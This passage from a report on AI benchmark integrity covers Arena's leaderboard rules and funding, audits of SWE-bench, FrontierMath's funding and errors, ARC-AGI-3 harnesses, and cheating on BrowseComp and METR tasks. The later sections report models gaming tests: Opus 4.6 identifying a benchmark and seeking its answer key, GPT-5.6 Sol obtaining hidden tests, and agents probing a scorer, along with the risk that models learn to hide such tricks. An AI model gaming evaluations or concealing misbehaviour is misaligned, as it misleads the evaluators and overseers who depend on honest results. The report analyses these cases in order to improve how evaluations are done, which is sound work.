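The operators have since changed several rules. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 a privately tested model carries a "preliminary" tag from release until it has enough new votes. This rule is broader than the operators' original plan, which covered only cases with more than ten variants. But they had also promised a threshold of 2,000 new votes, and the current policy requires only "enough".

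Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* sets out the policy as it stood in October 2026. It follows only some of the five recommendations that Singh and colleagues made:

| Recommendation in 2025 | Arena's policy in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private variants | Arena gives the results privately to the provider, which may also withdraw a model during the test |
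| Limit private variants, for example to three at a time | No fixed limit; providers may test several, "subject to our system's constraints" |
| Remove equal shares of proprietary and open models | No quotas; Arena may retire a model, for example because a newer or better-value one exists |
| Choose battles to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Public models usually have equal chances of selection, with adjustments for "leaderboard integrity and overall user experience" |
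| List every model that leaves | Arena keeps a public list of retired models |

The sampling rule has changed more than the table shows. Under the policy that LMArena (2025) published that September, a model's chance of selection rose with its score, which gave the leading companies more data. Arena says its calculation corrects for unequal sampling, which protects the ratings but doesn't give every developer the same amount of data. It still shares conversations with providers that test unreleased models, to help them improve those models.

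The new rules would probably prevent a repeat of the Maverick episode. A provider that wants a score before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release, and must make the model publicly available within two weeks. Arena removes the model if the two versions differ. Once a public model's test has begun, nobody can stop it, and Arena will publish the score.

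Arena's April policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let a provider choose the system prompt for its public model. The October policy no longer contains the sentence allowing this.

The calculation for 27 variants still holds after these changes, because a developer can still test them all, keep 26 results private and release the winner. The tag indicates that the score may fall, but not how many variants the developer tested.

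### Selling evaluations to the companies it ranks

Grants and donations funded the project at first. In May 2025, shortly after the dispute, it raised $100 million from investors, according to CNA's *AI startup LMArena triples its valuation to $1.7 billion in latest fundraise*. That September it launched a paid service that gives AI laboratories and other companies a detailed analysis of how models perform with its users.

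| Date | Funding round | Company valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | over $30 million (December 2025) |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | over $100 million (reached in June) |

The January figures come from LMArena's announcement (2026), which names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the companies it works with. The October figures come from *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) and UA.News' *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*. The investors named in these reports are mostly venture funds and include none of the laboratories at the top of the leaderboard. Arena's conflict of interest comes from its customers, which include companies whose products it ranks and which care a great deal about the rankings.

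Arena would find it hard to raise a customer's rating secretly, since it has published its ranking software and some of its data. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy*, as amended in mid-2025, also promised to release all the votes behind the public leaderboard. None of these sources reports that a payment has changed a rating. The more realistic risk is that payments could influence Arena's rules, since publishing every private score or limiting the number of variants would make the service less attractive to the companies that use it most. Customers may also learn from the paid analysis what Arena's voters like, much as a developer can from private testing.

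Arena presents itself as neutral. Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* reports, in Spanish, that when Arena announced the October funding, it said the world needed "a neutral third party" to measure how safe and aligned AI is in real use. That month it introduced an Alignment Index, which ranks models by how often they take unauthorised actions, attribute statements to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models lead the preliminary ranking, while Claude Opus 5.5 is sixth and Claude Fable ninth. That order may be correct, but a company that does business with OpenAI, rather than anonymous voters, decides which actions count as unauthorised.

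## SWE-bench, FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3: faulty questions, funding and test conditions

Even benchmarks that use a fixed scoring rule instead of voters' preferences need someone to write the questions, fund the work and set the test conditions. Each of these has caused trouble in a benchmark that developers cite when they launch models. SWE-bench tests whether a model can repair real software, FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems, and ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of small games without instructions.

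### How SWE-bench scores a repair

SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws its tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task is based on an issue, a public bug report or feature request, that the project's programmers have since resolved. The model gets the issue and the code as it was before the issue was resolved, and has to change the code without seeing the tests used for scoring. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct change. Others check that the rest of the program still works. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes.

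The project's programmers wrote the tests to check their own fix, so a different fix that works just as well may fail them. OpenAI found such cases in the original SWE-bench, along with issues that were too vague and tests that failed because of how the computer was set up. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 tasks, three to each task, and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which developers widely adopted.

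OpenAI rejected SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. According to its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the best score had risen only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. It examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not reliably solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4 percent).

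One of the 82 comes from pylint, a set of tools for checking Python code. The issue is a request for diagrams that show what type of data a program expects, such as text or a number. The programmer who resolved it wrote a new function called `get_annotation` and tests that load it by that name, which does not appear in the issue. A model that produces correct diagrams using a function with a different name will fail, because the tests stop with an error before checking any diagram.

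OpenAI found tests of this kind, which require details of the original repair, in 49 tasks. In another 26, the tests check for things the issue didn't mention. One task from sympy, a mathematics library, describes a single bug, but its tests cover three. Models often fixed the bug in the description and failed on the other two. The remaining seven tasks had other faults.

The 59.4 percent applies only to a set of tasks that OpenAI chose because its model did not reliably solve them. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4 percent of the full 500. If no model could solve them, the highest possible score would be 83.6 percent, and the best models were already close to that.

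But GPT-5.2 did solve 31 tasks that looked almost impossible. They make up 6.2 percent of the benchmark, slightly more than the whole improvement over the previous six months. One, from the web framework Django, has tests that require a setting called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added such a setting around version 4.1. Faulty tests therefore make contamination worse, because they give a clear advantage to a model that has memorized the repair. On a sound task, a model that can work out the repair does just as well.

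OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models for up to 15 turns about each task to look for contamination more widely. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of one repair from only the task's ID number. GPT-5 knew the solutions and could have given them away, so another model checked the strongest examples for leaks. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled old code that the repair deleted, which is weaker evidence because a model doing the task can read those lines anyway. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered. The experiment shows that the models had seen some of the material, but not how much this raised their scores.

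### The recommended replacement

OpenAI advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, had released the benchmark in September 2025. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) describes harder, more varied tasks and code that models have not yet seen. OpenAI had found a little contamination in the benchmark, but much less than in SWE-bench Verified.

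In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew this advice too. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks, on which the best score had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI had these reviewed in two ways. In one review, AI agents ran the tests and studied the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 tasks as broken (27.4 percent of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers examined each flagged task, and they identified 249 as broken (34.1 percent). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

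Some of these tasks had the same faults as SWE-bench Verified, and others had misleading descriptions. Both problems can make a good fix fail. But some tests checked too little, which raises scores because incomplete fixes can pass.

The best model scored 80.3 percent, which means it passed 587 tasks. The engineers' count leaves only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the lower count, it passed at least 56. Tests that checked too little were the main fault in about 69 tasks by the engineers' count and about 30 by the lower one, too few to explain all of these passes. To pass the other broken tasks, the model must have guessed what the original programmers wanted or remembered what they did.

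### Auditing a test that you also take

A company can benefit from discrediting a test on which it does badly or has little room left to improve. Even if the reviewers are honest, the company's choice of tasks can affect the result. In the Verified audit, OpenAI looked only at tasks that its model often failed. Reviewers of such tasks will find unfair failures but are unlikely to find undeserved successes. The Pro audit looked for undeserved successes too, but the engineers saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many faults the filter missed, or how often the engineers would have called an ordinary task broken.

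There are also good reasons to believe the audits. OpenAI names individual tasks, and anyone who reads Python can check that the pylint tests require a name that does not appear in the issue. The findings reflected badly on OpenAI's judgement, because it had helped to create one of these benchmarks and had recommended the other only five months before it changed its mind.

Outsiders have checked parts of the Pro audit. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, reports an audit of the entire set that found 15 to 24 percent of the tasks unsolvable. The person who wrote the post reported the problem to the benchmark's makers, who did not reply. Without the tasks whose main fault was that their tests checked too little, OpenAI's two counts come to about 23 and 25 percent of the benchmark, close to the top of that range. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent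 of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped Pro because it found some models copying solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research organisation, reports in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that its staff reproduced OpenAI's published score for GPT-5.4. This is good evidence that OpenAI reported the score accurately, but faulty tasks will produce the same misleading score no matter who runs them.

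OpenAI's audits are credible on individual faults because others can inspect them. The overall percentages deserve more caution, especially for SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI chose the tasks to audit based on one model's failures.

### Who paid for FrontierMath

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures progress in AI. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. A program can check the answer to each problem. Epoch publishes only a few examples, so the rest looked to outsiders like a held-out test, one whose makers keep the questions from developers and models.

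Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without mentioning OpenAI. On 20 December, OpenAI presented its model o3 and claimed a score of about 25 percent on the benchmark. In a new version of its paper, dated the same day, Epoch thanked OpenAI for its support. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, another LessWrong post, pointed out that the four earlier versions had not mentioned the company and that many of the mathematicians didn't know of its role. OpenAI already had access to the problems, which the mathematicians had tried to protect by signing confidentiality agreements and not discussing them by email.

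Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems. It had access to the problems and their solutions, but for a planned set of 50 it would get only the problems. Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the questions or answers with anyone else.

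The contract also required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly disclosing the company's involvement. Epoch asked for permission before its November announcement and received it before the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch, replying to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, said that not negotiating harder had been a mistake. Epoch acknowledges that, despite this restriction, it could have told all its mathematicians that an AI company was funding the benchmark, but it told only some of them.

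### What OpenAI could do with the problems

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems. Some readers wanted a written promise. One of the mathematicians doubted that a written promise would help much, since outsiders could hardly check whether OpenAI was keeping it and companies sometimes train on test data without noticing.

A harder objection to answer is that a developer can benefit from the problems without training on them. It can test many experimental versions of a model and keep the changes that raise the score, while a competitor has to wait for Epoch to test a finished model. OpenAI could therefore learn much more from FrontierMath than its rivals could, even if it kept its promise about training. These accounts give no evidence that it used the problems this way, and a company also benefits from keeping the test reliable.

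The 50 problems with withheld solutions offered some protection, but Epoch was unclear about whether the set existed yet. Besiroglu's reply suggested that it did, while Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, said that it was still in development. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* quotes Glazer as saying that he believed OpenAI's score but that Epoch couldn't vouch for it before testing the model on this set.

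In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, the economist Paul Romer objected even to the final plan because OpenAI would still see the problems, so they would not be new to the company. He was right that this falls short of a proper held-out test, since OpenAI's staff could solve the problems or use them for practice. But withholding the solutions does make it harder to measure progress on the problems automatically.

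A participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* later noted that results from this set did not seem to be public. Epoch's main results came from another set of 290 problems, which it confusingly called "private". The public couldn't see these problems, but OpenAI had the solutions to most of them.

OpenAI, not Epoch AI, ran the test behind o3's score. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* explains that Epoch's results might differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness or more computing power, or because it tested on an earlier set of 180 problems.

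Epoch promised to tell contributors about industry funding and access to data before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. It now states on FrontierMath's page that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Epoch also disclosed that the developer xAI had paid it to evaluate the model Grok 4 and provided computing credits. It reported that Grok 4 scored 2 percent on the hardest problems and noted that technical errors had affected eight of the 48, so the payment evidently did not lead to a flattering result. OpenAI still has special access to FrontierMath. Readers can now take that into account, but they can't tell how much of an advantage it gives the company.

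### Errors in 42 percent of the problems

In May 2026, Epoch announced in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that a review with the help of AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people had checked the results, the total was higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives the changes that Epoch released on 12 June:

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems left | Share with errors |
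|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 (the hardest) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Epoch had found a few errors before this. In January it corrected the grading program for one Tier 4 problem and credited five model entries whose answers had been right. It also found a mistake in the wording of a public example, which made the official answer wrong for the problem as written. Several models had solved that version correctly.

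The digital agency Digital Applied reports in *FrontierMath v2* (2026) that the June correction raised all scores and left the rankings much the same. We would expect this if most errors caused right answers to be marked wrong for all models alike. Older FrontierMath scores therefore probably understate ability, but are more reliable for comparing models.

Secrecy probably helps to explain why so many errors in FrontierMath lasted more than a year and a half. Keeping questions secret reduces contamination, but it left few people outside Epoch and OpenAI able to check them for mistakes, whereas any programmer can inspect a public SWE-bench task.

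One of Epoch's newer benchmarks avoids part of this problem by using questions that nobody has answered. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026. Models have to prove or disprove them in Lean, the proof-checking language, and every model has the same budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3 percent. No company can have the answers in advance, and there is no answer key that could contain mistakes. But mistakes are still possible in translating the conjectures into Lean. Epoch AI reports in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that AI translated 18 of the 68 under Epoch's direction, and warns that errors may remain.

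### ARC-AGI-3: one model, two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit. A player has to explore each game to work out its rules and goal. The score depends on how many levels the player completes and how many actions this takes compared with people. About 500 members of the public played the games to provide the comparison.

In September 2026, the foundation published two sets of results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface, and the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own features for managing the model's memory. For Astra, these features preserve hidden reasoning between requests and include "compaction", which summarises a long conversation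 so that the model can continue.

| Reasoning setting | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard (rounded) | Cost, Provider Adapter (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
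| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different harnesses and different reasoning settings. With reasoning at maximum in both harnesses, the gap is 35.9 points. The harness mattered more than the reasoning setting, since Astra scored far higher with the adapter and no extra reasoning than with the Standard harness and maximum reasoning.

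OpenAI had already argued for the second approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its staff were surprised by how badly an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played the games. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again at each move. It could still see its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced about a sixth as much output.

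ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, use these two features, and other developers can use them too. The higher figure is therefore more relevant to a buyer whose product will have them. It is also arguably the fairer comparison with people, since the human players could remember what they had just been thinking.

ARC Prize defends the lower figure as the better basis for comparing companies, because every model works under the same conditions. The foundation also believes a future AI with general, human-like ability should be able to solve the games with only the notes it chooses to keep. Evaluators can also read those notes, but they can't see the reasoning that the adapter preserves.

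If companies could bring any harness, a leaderboard might compare their engineering budgets. Noqta, a company that writes about AI development, reports that ARC Prize tested a harness built around particular public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on one game and zero on another. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet would therefore ban harnesses made for the benchmark but allow general settings that any customer can use, a rule that Astra's adapter meets.

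Both figures are legitimate, but people have used them carelessly. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's Standard-harness score of 7.8 percent. The fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a huge improvement.

In OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize says that Astra beat the human baseline for efficiency on 96 percent of ARC-AGI-3 levels. Astra achieved this with the adapter, which his statement doesn't mention. ARC Prize says it is not claiming that Astra has general human-like intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike much of the real world.

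Testers sometimes need to report more than the harness. Under its testing policy, ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once, which makes odd results hard to interpret, such as Astra's better Standard score with no extra reasoning than with a little. The policy also limits each run to $10,000, but all 12 runs in the table cost more, and the foundation's article on Astra doesn't explain why. A tester that enforces a spending limit for only some models is giving them different tests.

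Like Epoch, ARC Prize accepts money from companies whose models it tests. It publishes its donors' names and says donors get no special access to unpublished games and no control over the results. Staff and board members with an interest in a company must stay out of decisions about testing it, and three outside academics review the policy. These protections are better than FrontierMath's were at first, though readers still have to trust ARC Prize to enforce them.

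### What a fair benchmark needs

Correct questions are the most basic requirement, and one review before publication isn't enough to guarantee them. Three engineers had checked every task in SWE-bench Verified, yet OpenAI later found at least 82 faulty ones. A second review can start with 100 tasks chosen at random. If independent engineers find 30 of them broken, the 95 percent margin of error is nine percentage points either way, which is precise enough to show that the benchmark needs repair. The engineers should check tasks that models pass as well as tasks that models fail. After a correction, the makers need to give the benchmark a new version number so that readers know a higher score may come from a better answer key.

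Companies also need equal access to the questions. A benchmark can be public so that anyone can inspect it, or secret so that nobody can prepare for it. Giving one company exclusive access combines the disadvantages of both, because most outsiders can't check the questions and one competitor can practise on them. If the questions must stay secret, an auditor with no model in the comparison should be able to see them. Paying such auditors without making them dependent on the companies is a separate difficulty.

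Anyone who publishes or revises a score should state the test conditions, including the harness, reasoning setting, tools, spending limit and number of attempts. ARC Prize sets a good example by reporting scores from both harnesses, since a buyer can use one to compare companies and the other to estimate how a particular product will perform. According to TNW, the magazine Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five published figures after Astra's launch, including a competitor's FrontierMath score, which went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the set-up, but readers can't judge that explanation without knowing what had changed.

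Finally, a test's makers should disclose its funders before contributors begin work and again with the first published results. Banning money from AI companies might leave fewer good tests, because hard questions are expensive to write and check. But people also need to know who owns the problems and who can see the solutions. Epoch disclosed neither in its December 2024 acknowledgement, where it thanked OpenAI for its "support".

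## BrowseComp and METR's time horizon: what a system gains by exploiting a test

Even with correct questions and published test conditions, a score can mislead if the system finds a way to pass without doing the task. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 used leaked benchmark material to answer some web-search questions, which raised its score by about a quarter of a percentage point. A few months later, GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so often on programming tasks that its evaluators couldn't settle on a result. Their estimates of its time horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how they counted the cheating.

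### Eleven answers from leaked material

BrowseComp, a benchmark from OpenAI, tests whether a model can find obscure facts on the web. A model needs internet access to attempt its 1,266 questions, which makes contamination hard to prevent because material from the benchmark is also on the web.

Anthropic tested Opus 4.6 both as a single agent, with one copy of the model doing all the work, and as a multi-agent system, with one copy dividing the work among others. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) first gave scores of 83.97 percent for the single agent and 86.81 percent for the multi-agent system. In March, a month after publication, Anthropic ran an improved check for cheating and lowered both scores.

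In the multi-agent test, the check found 11 questions that the model had answered from leaked material. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test, cracked the encryption*, in two of these the model inferred that it was being tested, identified the benchmark and sought out the answers. In the other nine, it came across the leaked material while searching.

The model tried to find the benchmark's answers only after a lot of ordinary work. In one case, it processed about 30 million tokens and ran hundreds of failed searches before it raised the possibility that such a specific question came from a test. It tried the same approach on 16 other questions and failed for technical reasons. In four cases, it stopped looking for the fact and looked only for the benchmark, and it never gave a usable answer. Trying to exploit a test can therefore also lower a score,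 although the model might have failed those questions anyway.

Anthropic blocked the leaks and ran the 11 questions again. This time the model answered eight of them correctly. The percentages imply the following numbers of correct answers:

| Treatment of the 11 questions | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as correct | 1,099 | 86.81% |
| Block the leaks and rerun them | 1,096 | 86.57% |
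| Count them as wrong | 1,088 | 85.94% |

By Anthropic's method, the leaks raised the score by three questions, or 0.24 points. This is a better estimate than the 0.87 points in the last row, because the model could answer most of these questions without help. But Anthropic used a harsher rule for the single-agent test. It marked the three more such answers found there wrong without a rerun, which reduced the score to 83.73 percent. If Anthropic had applied that rule to both tests, the multi-agent version would have led by 2.2 points instead of the published 2.8.

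### Why a small error matters

The correction is much smaller than the margin of error, which is about 1.9 points either way for a test of this size, so it gives buyers no reason to choose a different model. It still matters for how much such tests can be trusted, partly because the original check missed all of these answers.

The same thing had happened in February with Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. An improved check found three more cases of cheating, and Anthropic lowered the score from 53.1 to 53.0 percent. Nobody knows how many cases the improved checks still miss, and outsiders can't easily find out because they would need the full records of what the model did. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the corrections, but a developer that checks less carefully for cheating will report a higher score.

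The error could also grow. If all 16 failed attempts had succeeded on questions the model would otherwise have got wrong, its score would have risen by another 1.3 points. A more capable model might well overcome the technical obstacles that stopped them. The two successful attempts followed long, fruitless searches, so deliberate cheating is probably most common on the hardest questions. Those questions also separate the best models once they can all answer the rest.

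Points gained by finding a benchmark's answer key on the web are no use to a customer. When someone asks an assistant for an obscure fact, there is no answer key, so the model has to find the fact itself.

Anthropic does not consider the episode an alignment failure (a model's failure to behave as its developers intend) because the company had not restricted how the model could search. That is a reasonable view of the model's conduct, but the score needs correcting either way. The nine accidental finds affected the uncorrected score more than the two deliberate ones.

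Some critics thought Anthropic had exaggerated the story. flyingpenguin's *Anthropic Says AI Cracked Encryption! The Key Was in the Lock*, a blog post, calls Anthropic's account disinformation. It argues that the answers were barely protected, so the company's talk of decryption made an easy step sound like a feat. It also argues that the story benefited both companies by making Anthropic's model look powerful and OpenAI's benchmark look well guarded. The dramatic version spread to an international database of AI incidents, where an AI-generated entry, OECD's *Claude Opus 4.6 Outsmarts AI Benchmark by Decrypting Answer Key* (2026), repeats it in the title.

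The blog has a good point about the language. But if the answers were easy to get, BrowseComp scores deserve less trust, because weaker models could get them too. Even the blog accepts that the model's success in getting around simple obstacles is interesting. It adds that real access controls stopped the model in several other attempts, which suggests that benchmark makers could prevent much of this behavior with ordinary security.

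### What a time horizon measures

The choice of rule changed the BrowseComp score by less than a point, but it made far more difference to a measurement by METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models. METR is best known for a chart of how long a task each new model can complete. According to *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express, AI companies have fought to outdo one another on this chart, and Wall Street investors study it closely.

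The chart shows each model's 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines this as the time people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model works. Models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, which mainly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. METR (2026) increased the set from 170 to 228 tasks that January. A model then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results. In a simplified form, the curve is:

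P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the formula gives a 67 percent chance of success on a one-hour task and 20 percent on an eight-hour task.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model can do and tasks that it can't. The best models now complete some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the set does little to limit how high the estimate can go. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above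 16 hours are unreliable with this task set.

Critics also question what the horizon means outside the test. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real research work. METR accepts part of this criticism. It describes its tasks as "cleaner" than most paid work, and found that models did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. METR (2026) also reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter on tasks where a model must operate a computer by looking at the screen.

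### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had given it access to before release. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same harness. It defines cheating as improving a result by exploiting a bug in the test or using a strategy the task doesn't allow. In some runs, for example, Sol obtained information about hidden tests or source code that gave away the expected answer.

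METR normally counts these runs as failures. For Sol, it also calculated what would happen under two other rules:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The choice of rule changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a horizon of 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, and behind Claude Mythos. A horizon of 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, would be more than 20 times the estimate for Opus 4.6.

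The gap is also large compared with the usual pace of progress. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that horizons on METR's chart had doubled every four months. At that rate, going from 11.3 hours to 270 would take about a year and a half. It would take more than two and a half years at the seven-month doubling time in the 2025 paper that introduced the measure.

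A small example shows why a rule about cheating can have such a large effect. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 12 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30 percent if cheating counts as failure, 50 percent if the evaluator discards those runs and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. With b equal to 1 in the formula, these rates give time horizons of about 5, 12 and 28 hours. The horizon therefore varies more than fivefold depending on how the evaluator counts four runs, and METR makes over a thousand runs in a full evaluation.

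METR did not consider any of its three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far outside the range in which METR's tasks give reliable results. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, and the resulting interval runs from less than two working days to more than five working years.

The figure of 11.3 hours comes from METR's standard method and is the most plausible of the three, but it depends heavily on how well METR detects cheating. A trick that METR misses counts as a success and raises the estimate. Counting detected cheating as failure can also make a model look too weak, because the model might have been able to do the task without cheating. On BrowseComp, Opus 4.6 could answer eight of the 11 questions without the leak. METR has published no comparable figure for Sol.

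METR therefore relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. It judged from these that Sol was not significantly ahead of other leading models in software and research work, and that it could not fully automate AI research. The conclusion may well be right, but both kinds of evidence have weaknesses. An outside test is supposed to check the scores a developer reports, and a trend can't show whether a new model has departed from it.

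### How evaluators should count cheating

The best way to score cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company choosing a coding assistant should count it as failure, because a program that passes its tests by a trick won't do the job. But that rule could falsely reassure someone assessing whether a model is dangerous. The model may be more capable than its legitimate successes suggest, and skill at finding flaws in computer systems is itself a risk. That evaluator also needs to know how high the result could plausibly be.

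Repairing the test and running it again, as Anthropic did, comes closest to measuring what a model can do honestly. This was practical for 11 questions. It would be harder for METR, whose evaluations typically take at least one to two weeks even without such repairs. The model might also find another flaw in a repaired task.

METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often systems cheat, so clearer instructions may reduce cheating. But if the evaluator adds a warning against cheating that the product doesn't include, the test may make the product look more honest than it is.

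The furniture shop could face the same choice. Suppose the manager finds that the assistant settled ten of its 179 successful tickets in the random draw by looking up how staff had settled the same tickets last quarter. The shop may want its assistant to look at old tickets, so this isn't necessarily misconduct. But a new customer's ticket won't have an answer in the archive. The manager removes the ten answers from the archive and runs those tickets again, and the assistant settles seven.

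| Treatment of the ten tickets | Result | Pass mark of 85% |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as successes | 179 of 200 (89.5%) | Pass |
| Discard them | 169 of 190 (88.9%) | Pass |
| Remove the answers and rerun them | 176 of 200 (88%) | Pass |
| Count them as failures | 169 of 200 (84.5%) | Fail |

The rerun gives her the best estimate of how the assistant will handle new tickets. But she should settle the rule, like the pass mark, before the test and apply it to every vendor.

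A rule against cheating is of little use if evaluators don't notice when it's broken. METR uses language models and keyword searches to find possible cheating in the records of its runs, looks through the records by hand, and has several people review the suspicious ones. Evaluators also have to protect the scorer. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI-hosting company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

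A model gets no obvious benefit from a higher score on METR's tasks. The most likely explanation for the cheating is training. Developers train models on many tasks that a program can check, and if the program rewards a trick as much as a real solution, the model learns to use tricks. It may then do the same in a test. If so, developers can reduce cheating by repairing their training tasks, although penalising only the tricks they detect could teach a model to hide its tricks.

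METR was somewhat reassured by how openly Sol had misbehaved. OpenAI had detected and reported the problems, so METR thought the company would probably notice more serious ones too. METR could become more concerned if a later model showed much less bad behaviour, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. The warning is sensible, but it means that a low rate of cheating is hard to interpret. METR says that evaluators would need deep access to a developer's internal systems to tell whether a model had improved or had only become better at hiding bad behaviour.

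Evaluators can at least publish enough for readers to judge the effect of their choices. METR gave results under all three rules, which is much more informative than a single figure, but didn't state in its summary how many runs involved cheating. Anthropic gave the number of answers it had corrected but used different rules for its two BrowseComp scores. Readers need the number of such cases, the rule applied to them, and the results under other rules if these would change the conclusion.

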